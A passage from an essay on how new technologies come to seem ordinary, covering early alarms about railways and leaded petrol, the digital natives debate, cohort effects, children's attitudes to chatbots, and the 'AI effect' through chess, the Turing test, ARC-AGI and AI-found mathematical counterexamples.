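Leaded petrol is the most troubling of the six because the early alarm was correct. In 1924, a year after it went on sale, workers making the additive in New Jersey became delirious and died. Several cities and states stopped sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed, and for about fifty years drivers hardly thought about the lead. The response to asbestos took even longer. British factory inspectors reported harm from the dust in 1898, but Britain didn't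 ban the last type until 1999.

Smoking shows that a baseline can reverse. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and an ashtray on an office desk was ordinary. Lighting a cigarette in a meeting today would surprise people.

### What differed

Visible accidents don't explain why some technologies became ordinary and others didn't. On the day the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, a locomotive fatally injured William Huskisson, a prominent member of Parliament, in front of the invited guests. Railway and airline accidents went on to kill many people in public, yet both technologies became ordinary. Nuclear power had far fewer accidents, but the ones at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 emptied whole towns and left invisible contamination.

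Personal control seems to matter more, at least control over whether to be exposed to a risk. A rail passenger cannot control the train but can decide not to board it. A family living beside a reactor, or under the path of a supersonic jet, has to move house to avoid the risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. The exact ratio is doubtful, but these examples fit the pattern he described. Leaded petrol does not, because people accepted it even though everyone breathed its fumes without choosing to. People can object to an imposed risk only if they know about it, and they could not notice the lead in the air.

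All of these technologies had opponents, whose success depended on whether they had some means of stopping them. The poet William Wordsworth campaigned against a railway in the Lake District in 1844, and Edison's associates campaigned against alternating current, but neither could block the technology nationally. Opponents of nuclear power could use planning hearings and, in Italy, a referendum. European campaigners against GM food put pressure on supermarkets, which could drop it at little cost because, unlike electric light, it offered people no obvious benefit.

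Cheap-fare rules helped make train travel ordinary, and safety rules did the same for flying. Regulators also ended leaded petrol and indoor smoking long after both had become normal, usually once researchers had measured the harm and a substitute was available. Joerges, writing satirically, makes the serious point that railways became much safer partly because people had worried about them. If fear leads to better brakes and signals, the accidents people feared may not happen, and the fear will then look foolish.

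#### The selection error

The technologies around us are mostly the ones that survived, so their histories tend to show fear giving way to acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 new technologies alarm people. Sixty become ordinary and prove reasonably safe, 25 fail or remain controversial, and 15 become ordinary but later prove so harmful that governments ban them. A historian who studies only the technologies in everyday use today will look at the first 60 and find that the alarm was mistaken every time, when it was mistaken in 60% of all cases.

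Studying famous failures doesn't correct the error, because they are a selected sample too. The six in the table show that acceptance is neither inevitable nor permanent, but not how often it fails. To estimate that, researchers would have to list technologies when they were new, including ones since forgotten, such as Marvin's messages on the clouds, and track them all. The list would also need to include technologies that frightened nobody, since people can be as wrong to be calm about a new technology as to be alarmed by it.

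### Did it get faster?

Adoption has sped up, but not steadily, and the size of the change depends on when the clock starts.

| Technology in the United States | Start | Halfway point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | First commercial central power station, 1882 | Half of homes wired, about 1924 | 42 |
| Flight | First scheduled airline, 1914 | Half of adults had flown, early 1970s | Nearly 60 |
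| Internet, counted from the Web | Web opens to the public, 1991 | Half of adults online, 2000 | 9 |
| Internet, counted from its first network | ARPANET, 1969 | Half of adults online, 2000 | 31 |

Flight spread more slowly than electricity, even though it came later and a single trip is enough to count someone as having flown. The internet appears to have spread nearly five times as fast as electricity if counted from the start of the Web, but only about a third faster if counted from ARPANET, the research network it grew out of. British railways don't fit in the table because their figures count journeys, not people, and one commuter could account for hundreds of journeys.

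Broader data support some acceleration. Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. One reason is that newer technologies can use infrastructure built for older ones. Buildings had to be wired for electricity, but the internet at first used existing telephone lines and sockets, and Nye thinks the standardised electrical system created ideal conditions for digital technology. People needed only a browser to use chatbots, which spread even faster.

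Nobody has consistently measured whether normalization has sped up over the past two centuries. Scattered evidence suggests that people who used a technology regularly could get used to it quickly even in the nineteenth century. Emerson was bored by trains in 1843, when most people in the world had never seen one. In contrast, the German couples took until the 2010s to stop treating the internet as something that belonged in a separate room, although many had had it at home for a decade. But a large part of the population clearly gets to try a new technology sooner than it used to. Electric light could still amaze a Tennessee farmer about fifty years after Pearl Street's first customers switched theirs on. Now hundreds of millions of people can first encounter a technology within months of each other, so their amazement may begin and fade at about the same time.

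## Growing up with a technology: the digital natives debate

Hundreds of millions of people may first use a technology within the same few months, but they do so at different ages. In *How to Stop Worrying and Learn to Love the Internet*, the comic novelist Douglas Adams (1999) proposed that age decides how they react to it. In his account, people regard whatever existed when they were born as normal. They find anything invented between then and their thirtieth birthday exciting, and with luck they can make a career out of it. They think anything invented later is against the natural order, until it has been around for about ten years and gradually turns out to be all right.

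Adams was joking, and he wasn't fussy about the ages. Belshaw, in *There's a Douglas Adams quotation for every occasion*, quotes a version from the posthumous collection *The Salmon of Doubt*, in which the exciting years run from fifteen to thirty-five and later inventions get no reprieve. Still, the 1999 rules contain claims that someone could test:

- People born after a technology arrived find it less remarkable than people born before, even if both groups use it equally.
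- Among people who were alive when it arrived, the young are enthusiastic and the old are hostile, with the change at around thirty.
- The hostility of older people mostly fades within about ten years.

Some early railway passengers fit these claims. Fanny Kemble, who loved the ride, was 20, and Thomas Creevey, who came home with a headache, was in his sixties. But Ralph Waldo Emerson, who was born well before passenger railways, found them dull at 39, which doesn't fit. A few famous passengers can't show whether the claims are true in general.

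If the claim about ten years is right, a survey taken soon after a technology arrives will show a wide gap between young and old, and much of that gap will later disappear.

### Natives and immigrants

Adams compared the adults of 1999 to speakers of a pidgin, the makeshift language people create when they have none in common. He compared their children to the children of pidgin speakers, who turn the pidgin into a full language. Two years later, the American education writer Marc Prensky made a similar comparison famous in *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants* (2001). He called students "native speakers" of the language of computers, video games and the internet. Their teachers, he argued, had learned it late and kept an accent, which showed when they printed out their emails or phoned to ask whether one had arrived.

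Prensky thought this was the biggest problem in education. By his figures, the average new graduate had spent less than 5,000 hours reading, over 10,000 playing video games and 20,000 watching television. He said such students wanted information fast, did several things at once and preferred pictures to text. He thought their brains had very likely changed physically and their ways of thinking certainly had. He therefore wanted schools to go faster, with fewer steps, and to teach through computer games. His company made such games, including one in which engineers learned design software by playing a secret agent who had to build tools with it.

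Prensky supported his claim about brains with experiments in which practice or surroundings had changed them. Rats in more stimulating cages developed thicker sensory areas in as little as two weeks, and people who practised a finger-tapping sequence for weeks came to use a larger area of motor cortex for it. None of the experiments compared people who had grown up with computers with people who had not. They also fit badly with his division between natives and immigrants, because if brains change throughout life, as he stressed, the brain of a teacher who takes up computers at fifty should change too. Many teachers had also grown up with television, the largest item in his count of hours.

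The word "native" combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that young people find a technology unremarkable, and the other is that they are skilled with it or think differently because of it. Children find their mother tongue ordinary and also speak it fluently, but familiarity and skill often don't go together with machines. Most people who grew up with electric light never think about it, and most couldn't wire a house. Prensky imagined students wondering what it means to "dial" a number, which illustrates a shifted baseline but has nothing to do with skill.

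### How skilled the natives were

Nearly all of Prensky's critics attacked the claim about skill and thinking. In *The 'Digital Natives' Debate*, Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008) found that it rested mostly on anecdote and appeals to common sense. They cited an American survey of 4,374 students at 13 institutions. Most of the students owned a computer, but only about 21% made their own content for the web. They compared the debate to a moral panic because people were demanding urgent reform on little evidence.

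Helsper and Eynon (2010), in *Digital Natives: Where Is the Evidence?*, used a national survey of British people aged 14 and over. Younger people behaved more like Prensky's natives, but education, experience, confidence and the range of things a person did online predicted this behaviour at least as well as age. Helsper and Eynon concluded that adults can become natives, which undermines the metaphor. The data were correlational, though, and confidence may be as much a result of skill as a cause of it.

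In *The Myths of the Digital Native and the Multitasker*, Kirschner and De Bruyckere (2017) reviewed later research and found no generation that was good with information simply because it had grown up with computers. They also rejected the idea that young people can do several demanding tasks at once. People switch between the tasks and lose time and accuracy with each switch, so lessons designed for multitaskers could make pupils learn less.

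The best data come from the International Computer and Information Literacy Study, which sets practical computer tasks for pupils in their eighth year of school. About 46,000 pupils took part in 2018, most of them born a few years after Prensky's article appeared.

| Level reached in 2018 | What pupils at this level can typically do | Share of pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Less than the simplest tasks the test can measure | 18% |
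| 1 | Follow basic instructions, such as opening a link in a new tab | 25% |
| 2 | Find information that is stated explicitly, make simple edits | 36% |
| 3 | Search for and choose information independently | 19% |
| 4 | Judge how relevant and credible information is | 2% |

Forty-three percent of pupils did not reach Level 2, the same share as in the European Union in 2023. Almost all of these pupils must have been used to computers, so the results show that many pupils can be familiar with a technology without being skilled at using it.

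Only pupils took the test, so it doesn't show that older people would have done better. When the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested adults' ability to solve problems on a computer in 2011 and 2012, about half of those aged 16 to 24 reached the top two levels, against about 12% of those aged 55 to 65. Prensky was right that young adults were more capable on average, though he greatly exaggerated their ability. But Kenneth Green, who directed a project on computing in American universities, told Campus Technology (2011) that some older students arrived with better technology skills than full-time undergraduates of the usual age.

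### Age, year and year of birth

If young people find a technology less strange than their parents do, it may be because they are young, in which case their attitude will change as they get older (an age effect), or because of when they were born, in which case they will keep it for life (a cohort effect). Period effects change everyone's attitudes at once, as a famous accident might. A single survey of both students and staff, such as one at Ulster University, can't separate age effects from cohort effects.

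Repeating the survey doesn't solve the problem. The table below uses invented scores from 0 to 100 for how strange people find some technology.

| Age when surveyed | 2005 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

People who were 20 in 2005 scored 40 that year, and again at age 30 in 2015 and age 40 in 2025. Each cohort seems to keep its attitude for life and to score 10 points lower than the one born ten years earlier.

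But the year of birth may have had no effect. Suppose that people find the technology 10 points stranger for each decade they age, and 10 points less strange for each calendar decade that passes. The two changes cancel out as a cohort ages, so the cohort born in 1985 stays at 40. The same assumptions reproduce every other number in the table.

The reason is arithmetic. Age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so age − year + birth year is always zero. Write the score as

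score = constant + a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Adding any number k to a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every predicted score unchanged. With time measured in decades, the cohort explanation has a = 0, p = 0 and c = −10. With k = 10, it becomes a = 10, p = −10 and c = 0, which is the explanation without cohorts. With k = 5, half the change is due to cohorts. More surveys would not help, because all these explanations predict the same score for every age in every year. Following the same people for decades would not help either, because they all age one year per year.

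Researchers therefore have to add an assumption, for example that people's attitudes don't change with age between 30 and 40. The 10-point difference between those ages in each survey would then be a cohort effect. Researchers can't test this assumption with the data in the table, and if it is wrong, the conclusion may be too.

A sudden jump in hostility at a particular age is easier to interpret than a steady change with age. Suppose that when a technology arrives, hostility jumps at age thirty. If hostility depends on how old people were when the technology arrived, as Adams thought, the jump should be at forty ten years later, unless people have calmed down by then, as he also predicted. If being over thirty makes people hostile, the jump should still be at thirty.

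It also helps that some technologies reached different places at different times. Of two people aged 40 in the same year, one may have had electricity since age 5 and the other since age 30. Neither age nor year of birth can explain a difference between them. But the first has had electricity for 35 years and the second for 10. Among people of the same age, an earlier start always means more years with the technology, so the effect of starting early is still hard to distinguish from the effect of long practice.

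Young children and adults judge location trackers differently. In research described in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman showed people from age 4 to adulthood how a tracker on a backpack or a dog's collar works, and asked how acceptable it was to track someone else's belongings. Children younger than about 11 thought almost entirely about finding lost things and showed no unease. Adults consistently disliked the idea, and some called it an invasion of privacy.

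Attitudes to tracking changed sharply at around age 11, though a child of 8 and one of 14 have grown up with much the same devices. If being born six years apart makes little difference, age is a better explanation than the fact that the young children, unlike the adults, were born into a world of trackers. In that case, many of the children who now see nothing wrong with tracking will come to dislike it.

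### Children who met chatbots early

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so people who have never lived without it are now about four at most. Nobody has studied their opinions. The children surveyed and tested so far were born earlier, and by Adams's 1999 rules they should find ChatGPT exciting. Studies of them can show what happens when people first use chatbots in childhood, but generational amnesia, in which the young never knew the earlier conditions, has hardly had time to begin.

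Many European children use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The research network EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries between April and November 2025. On average, 72% had used generative AI in the past month. The share rose from 45% at ages 9–10 to 86% at ages 15–16. National figures ranged from 40% in Ireland to 94% in Austria, excluding an implausible 100% in the Czech Republic. Small differences between surveys mean little. In Ireland, for example, the network found that 9% of children aged 9–10 and 24% of those aged 11–12 used it, while The Irish Times' *Children increasingly interacting with chatbots, survey finds* (2025) reported 26% for ages 8 to 12 from a charity's survey of more than 9,000 children.

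The network also interviewed 244 teenagers, and some remembered that AI seemed odd at first. A chatbot had appeared one day inside Snapchat, a messaging app they already used. Katarina, a 15-year-old in Serbia, found it "kind of weird" to get answers without knowing who was writing them. Others described how quickly everyone got used to it. These teenagers had to get used to AI just as adults did, so in that sense they aren't natives.

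#### Indifference

AI seems to have since become a dull subject for some children. Among those who didn't use it, the most common reasons were having no interest in it and seeing no need for it. In the four countries where children were asked about the next ten years, 37% had no opinion on how AI would affect their lives, or didn't know. Teenagers who played with chatbots often did so because they were bored. Gioino (2026), in *Kids don’t ‘Google it’ anymore*, reports that young people now say "search it up", a phrase that names no company. This could be another case of a name changing as a technology becomes ordinary, though the phrase may well be older than chatbots.

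But children can find chatbots ordinary and still worry about what AI will become. The network's larger report that September found that four in ten children aged 10 to 16 feared that AI might surpass human intelligence and escape human control (EU Kids Online, 2026).

#### Trust

The best evidence about trust comes from an experiment that Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues ran in Uppsala, Sweden, in 2025, which SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes. They tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child first chatted with ChatGPT's voice mode for about five minutes. The child then heard 21 questions and chose whether to ask ChatGPT on an iPad or a parent in another room by phone for each one. Only the chosen source could hear the child and answer.

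The researchers scored the choices from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). There were seven questions of each kind, so the scores can be converted into the number of questions the average child asked ChatGPT.

| Kind of question | Example | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far away the Moon is | 4.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Other people | What a silent stare means | 4.9 of 7 | 4.9 of 7 |
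| The child's own life | The child's first word | 2.2 of 7 | 1.4 of 7 |

The researchers expected children to prefer ChatGPT for facts and parents for questions about the child's own life. They made no prediction about questions on other people, but the children chose ChatGPT for these at least as often as for facts. One child said the AI knew more about everything, "but my mom knows more about me."

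Most of the children (82%) said the AI could make mistakes, so they didn't trust it blindly. Of the 35 eight-year-olds, 94% said so, but only one thought a parent knew more than the AI. Perhaps they judged, reasonably, that the AI could sometimes be wrong and still be better than a parent to ask about the Moon.

The choices are harder to interpret as a sign of normalization. The children had just spent five minutes with an entertaining machine that had been told their names and interests, and they could talk to their parents any day. They may have chosen ChatGPT because it was still exciting. The researchers acknowledge that novelty may have played a part, and they didn't ask the children to explain their choices. A repeat with children who had used a voice chatbot daily for a year would be more informative. If those children chose it less often, novelty would be a likely reason for the original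 choices. The families also all came from one university city, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

Girouard and Gelman's research makes novelty a less likely explanation for the factual questions. By age 7, children in their studies often preferred technological sources to teachers, other adults and friends for facts. But children who prefer a machine in an experiment may not rely on one outside it. EU Kids Online asked children in six countries why they used AI, if they did. Saving time was the most common reason, at 40%, and trusting AI more than other sources was among the least common.

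Few children seem to depend on chatbots for emotional help. In a survey of more than 24,000 students in England, 2.7% had used one for mental health support, and nearly all of those had also gone to friends, family or professionals (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). The figure was 15% in the European survey, which asked more broadly about discussing worries and getting advice.

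#### Disdain

Some children use "AI" as an insult. A Yahoo article excerpted by HomeWord describes a widely shared post by the writer Joan Westenberg, whose 9-year-old and the child's classmates say "that's AI" to mean "I don't believe you." Other parents replied that their children did the same. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, told Yahoo that this is semantic broadening, in which a specific term takes on a more general meaning, and that it happens constantly.

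Nobody has counted how many children talk this way, and the reports come from parents, who may notice the phrase more once they have read about it. Parents can also know little about their children's experience with AI. In research at the University of Oulu in Finland, almost all the parents believed that their child hardly used AI and knew little about it, but the children were using it regularly.

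If the phrase is as common as the reports suggest, it is good evidence of normalization, because the insult works only if everyone in the playground already knows what AI is and what its products tend to look like. It also reflects a changed baseline for trusting pictures. Adults grew up assuming that footage of a football match was real. In *What ‘AI slop’ is really doing to distrusting Gen Alpha kids*, Margolis describes showing his six-year-old grandson old black-and-white footage of Nottingham Forest. Within ten seconds the boy said "fake" and turned away. The footage was real, but the same suspicion would often be right about a video online.

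Children may despise AI-generated pictures and still ask a chatbot how far away the Moon is. Their opinion of AI seems to depend on how well it works for a given purpose. *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (University of Washington, 2026) describes how researchers watched eight children play with AI toys. The children began by politely asking the toys' names. After the toys kept misunderstanding them, the children called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean. Eight children are too few to generalise from, but their opinions changed within one visit, and the change had nothing to do with when they were born.

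Teenagers disagree with one another too. NPR interviewed seven of them for *How do young people feel about AI?* (2026). A 15-year-old in Ohio described ChatGPT as like a friend, while a 16-year-old in Texas was "very against AI" because it made thinking optional. The polling firm Gallup said of Generation Z, born from about 1997 to 2012, that "adoption is plateauing, enthusiasm is declining, and skepticism is rising" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Members of this generation were between about 10 and 25 when ChatGPT came out, so by Adams's rules they should be the most enthusiastic about it.

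Fortune suggests that AI put young people off because schools and employers told them to learn it. Adults used to panic about technologies that children loved, but this time adults loved it first. That may partly explain why young people's enthusiasm fell, but their birth years can't, because Gallup was describing a change within one generation over a short time.

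## The AI effect: no longer calling solved problems AI

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence, or a program as AI, once machines do the task well. Computer scientists have complained about it for half a century. It may be one reason why new abilities soon seem mundane. But it differs from simply getting used to a chess computer, because someone who says that chess never took intelligence is making an argument, which may be right.

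### From Turing to the sayings of the 1980s

The mathematician Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" in a 1948 report (quoted in Gonçalves, 2025, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*). He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Two people could disagree about whether the same machine was intelligent because one of them had found out the rules it followed.

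In 1950 Turing proposed his test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wanted judges who were not experts on machines. Gonçalves thinks one reason was that Turing expected experts to explain away the machine's success. But Turing predicted that by the end of the century the public would talk about machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

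*Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates the later sayings. In 1971 Donald Michie reported that Bertram Raphael, another AI researcher, defined the field as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. In 1979 the writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" whenever a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers. By 1984 people were repeating a short, anonymous version, "If it works, it isn't AI."

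The attributions of two of the best-known versions are unreliable. Many people credit John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The earliest attribution O'Toole found dates from October 2011, just after McCarthy died. Three well-known books on AI repeat the attribution, and all three cite the same 2012 article. McCarthy may have said it, but similar jokes had been going around for decades.

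The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported in 1979 that the computer scientist Larry Tesler had said "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later wrote that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

Most of the people behind these sayings worked in AI and had an interest in getting credit for their programs. The sayings are good evidence that researchers felt they got too little credit, but they don't show how many other people had changed their minds about what counts as AI.

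### The label, the criterion and the credit

The two versions of Tesler's remark differ in meaning. If *AI* is whatever machines can't do yet, a program is no longer called AI once it works. The version that defines *intelligence* this way implies that people change their criterion for intelligence, since a task stops counting as a sign of it once a machine can do it.

A problem can stop being called AI without anyone changing their mind about what intelligence is. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics. Early AI researchers wrote programs to factorise polynomials and do calculus, and they succeeded so well that the work became part of the study of algorithms.

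In the sayings, work loses the AI label because it succeeds, but it can also lose the label when the field fails. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the "AI winters", when funders cut their money after researchers had promised too much. Work on practical problems such as speech and image processing continued, often without the name, which researchers had reason to drop because AI had a bad reputation.

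IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had been a proxy for thinking, but after the match it suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence.

People can also agree that a task takes intelligence but deny that the intelligence came from the machine. Rodney Brooks, then the head of MIT's AI laboratory, complained to *Wired* in 2002 that whenever researchers figured out a piece of intelligence, it stopped seeming magical and people called it just a computation. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) lists the usual explanations, such as that the program merely tried a huge number of possibilities or that the intelligence was really the programmers'. Critics also point out that many programs fail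 if someone changes the task slightly, which is a more useful complaint because anyone can test it.

### Bias or learning

The argument that the AI effect is a bias goes roughly like this:

1. Before any machine could do a certain task, people said that it took intelligence.
2. A machine now does the task.
3. Nobody has learned anything else about what the task takes.
4. People now say that the task doesn't take intelligence.
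5. So they have changed their minds without a good reason, probably because they want humans to remain special.

Hofstadter has argued for something like the last step. Scientific American reports that he thinks people downgrade an ability to a mere mechanical skill to preserve humanity's distinction. The idea of that distinction is old. Pothos and Widdows (2025) point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that European schools taught logic from the third century to the nineteenth with a diagram, the tree of Porphyry, that set humans apart as the rational animal.

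The third premise is the weak point, because seeing how the machine succeeds can teach people what the task requires. Humans play chess well with abilities that also help them do other things, so it was reasonable to guess that a machine would need those abilities too. Deep Blue played well without them. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could not even play checkers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new machine has general intelligence, and that a machine with general intelligence would beat the world champion 90% of the time. Let p be the chance that a machine without it would win. If the machine wins, the probability that it has general intelligence is

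(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × p)

| | Before anyone knew that search was enough | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a machine without general intelligence wins (p) | 1% | 50% |
| Probability that a winning machine has general intelligence | 91% | 17% |

The same victory is strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in the other, and the person has reasoned correctly both times. Even in the weaker case the win counts for a little, since 17% is more than 10%. Someone who says that the win shows nothing about intelligence would also have to say that other machines' losses showed nothing, because a loss can count against intelligence only if a win would have counted for it.

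The first premise is also doubtful, because "people" may refer to different people at different times. If some experts say that chess takes intelligence and others say decades later that it doesn't, perhaps nobody has changed their mind.

One way to tell bias from learning is to check whether the objector raised the objection before the machine succeeded. If so, it wasn't invented to explain away the success. This check works best on individuals, since someone will have raised almost any objection in advance. It also tests only whether people are honest, and a late objection may still be correct, because nobody could be sure that search would beat a world champion until it did. It therefore helps to check whether the machine also does well at tasks unlike the original one, as it should if that task is a good test of general intelligence.

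### Chess, conversation and colored grids

Critics rejected chess as a test of machine intelligence in 1949, 48 years before Deep Blue won, so their objection can't have been a reaction to losing. According to Gonçalves, Turing had been happy to use chess as a first test, but his critics dismissed the game because it was rule-bound. Two of them, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, wanted machines to master human language instead.

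In the 1979 book that made Tesler's remark famous, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He changed his criterion after the fact, as Tesler would have predicted, but he said so openly, and he was right that Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

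#### The Turing test

Machines have since met the demand for language, at least in short conversations. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when told to play a particular kind of person, as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23% of the time.

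The usual objection is that the test measures how easily people are fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, had shown by 1966 how readily people attribute understanding to a program. The objection therefore predates this result and passes the check on timing. But it explains the result poorly, because the judges had a real person to compare with the machine, and ELIZA's tricks mostly failed on them.

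Kabbach (2025) raises a different objection in *Normality and the Turing Test*. He argues that Turing's test is about average human intelligence, mistakes included, and that models like ChatGPT are unlikely to pass because their makers want them to be correct. Jones and Bergen's results partly support him, since judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time when it wasn't told to play a character. But the instructions for the character were only a few paragraphs long, so this is a small obstacle.

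The bias reading is more convincing here than with chess, because the critics themselves chose language as the criterion. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before machines managed it, that learning and using language takes no intelligence. Scientific American notes that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news. The lack of coverage is weaker evidence of bias, because by 2025 millions of people had been talking to chatbots for more than two years and may have found the result important but unsurprising.

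#### ARC-AGI

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that he meant to be hard for machines with narrow skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as mirroring it or recoloring certain cells, and then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

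The best program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved 21% of the hidden puzzles. The record rose to 30% in the contests of 2022 and 2023, and the winner in 2024 reached 53.5%. Soon afterwards OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set of puzzles, using computing that cost an estimated $346,000.

Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough but said that ARC-AGI was not an acid test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Pfister and Jud concluded that o3 had succeeded through "massive trialling". A program can check any guessed rule against the test's example pairs before submitting an answer, so with enough computing power it can try one combination of simple operations after another. Most problems outside the test don't allow this. For example, a company can't try out a thousand business plans before choosing one.

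Pfister and Jud's idea of intelligence predates o3, although they published their objection after its score and then proposed a new, more varied test, which looks like the AI effect. They build on a distinction Chollet made in 2019, before any of the scores, between skill, which solves a known kind of problem, and intelligence, which produces new skills for unknown ones. The weakness they describe had also been visible since 2020, when the winning program worked by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Their account of how o3 works is less certain, because OpenAI had not published its method.

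A harder version of the puzzles followed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a best score of 24% in the 2025 competition, which limits the computing power entries can use. Commercial models running without that limit have since scored far higher. If critics now reject the harder version too, it matters whether they said in advance what would satisfy them.

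### The mathematics of 2026

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he doubted current tools could reach genuine AGI but thought "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. He meant the ability to solve many kinds of complex problem by improvised means, possibly including brute force or tricks from the training data. He thought the results could be both impressive and disappointing, just as awe at a magic trick can fade when someone learns how it was done. Turing made almost the same point in 1948 about learning the rules a machine follows.

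Seven months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its language model Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the whole map.

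Fable's map takes three numbers to three numbers, and its Jacobian determinant is always −2. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed this with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

#### Who or what deserves the credit

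In *Brute intelligence*, the blogger benn quotes Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, as saying that the result did not make him update his "priors" about AI. Blumberg thought AI would find a short counterexample if one existed and people had missed it because searching was tedious. He still considered the result a significant achievement, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

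Tao seems to have disagreed that the search was ordinary. He explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that about 1,300 equations had to hold at once for the determinant to be constant. The map consists of three polynomials, and a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He called the cancellation a "massive miracle" and thought brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

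Others had meanwhile worked out where the map comes from, and Tao went through the explanation himself. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same cubic. Mathematicians can build the counterexample from this simple fact. This explains most of what had seemed miraculous, although Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

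So the word "search" covers two different things. One is blind search through coefficients, which would almost certainly have failed. The other is what benn calls "brute intelligence", which means repeatedly forming educated guesses, testing them and learning from the results. Human mathematicians work in much the same way, so this is a poor reason to deny a machine credit for intelligence.

Other people gave the credit to humans. IBM titled its article *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*. In the announcement, Alpöge credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. But the human share can be very small. Days later the mathematician Dmitry Rybin used ChatGPT to disprove a different conjecture. As benn describes it, Rybin began by telling the model to "do a breakthrough" and then sent three more messages, all urging it to keep going.

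Blumberg made his remark after the success, so we can't tell from it what he had expected beforehand. Recorded forecasts are better evidence of that. But he had helped set a test in advance. According to Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), his team gave several models ten problems that February and kept its own solutions off the internet until afterwards. Fixing the questions first makes it harder for anyone, including the people who wrote them, to decide later that they were too easy.

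By August, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) had sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*. He thought they showed both the abilities and the limits of the best models. The second category would also include a great deal of respected human mathematics.

#### Was solving problems ever the point?

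In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster (2026) recalls writing on September 7, 2026, that mathematics had reached a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The next day, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up the comparison and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go.

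The comparison fails in one important way, because Deep Blue played only chess, while Fable and ChatGPT also write code and answer questions about almost anything. The best argument for revising the chess test, that the winner could do nothing else, therefore doesn't apply to them. Critics can still say that the models' abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability beyond it. It adds that an obvious mistake doesn't disprove outstanding general intelligence either, so critics can't dismiss these systems just by pointing to such mistakes, which is the most popular way of doing so.

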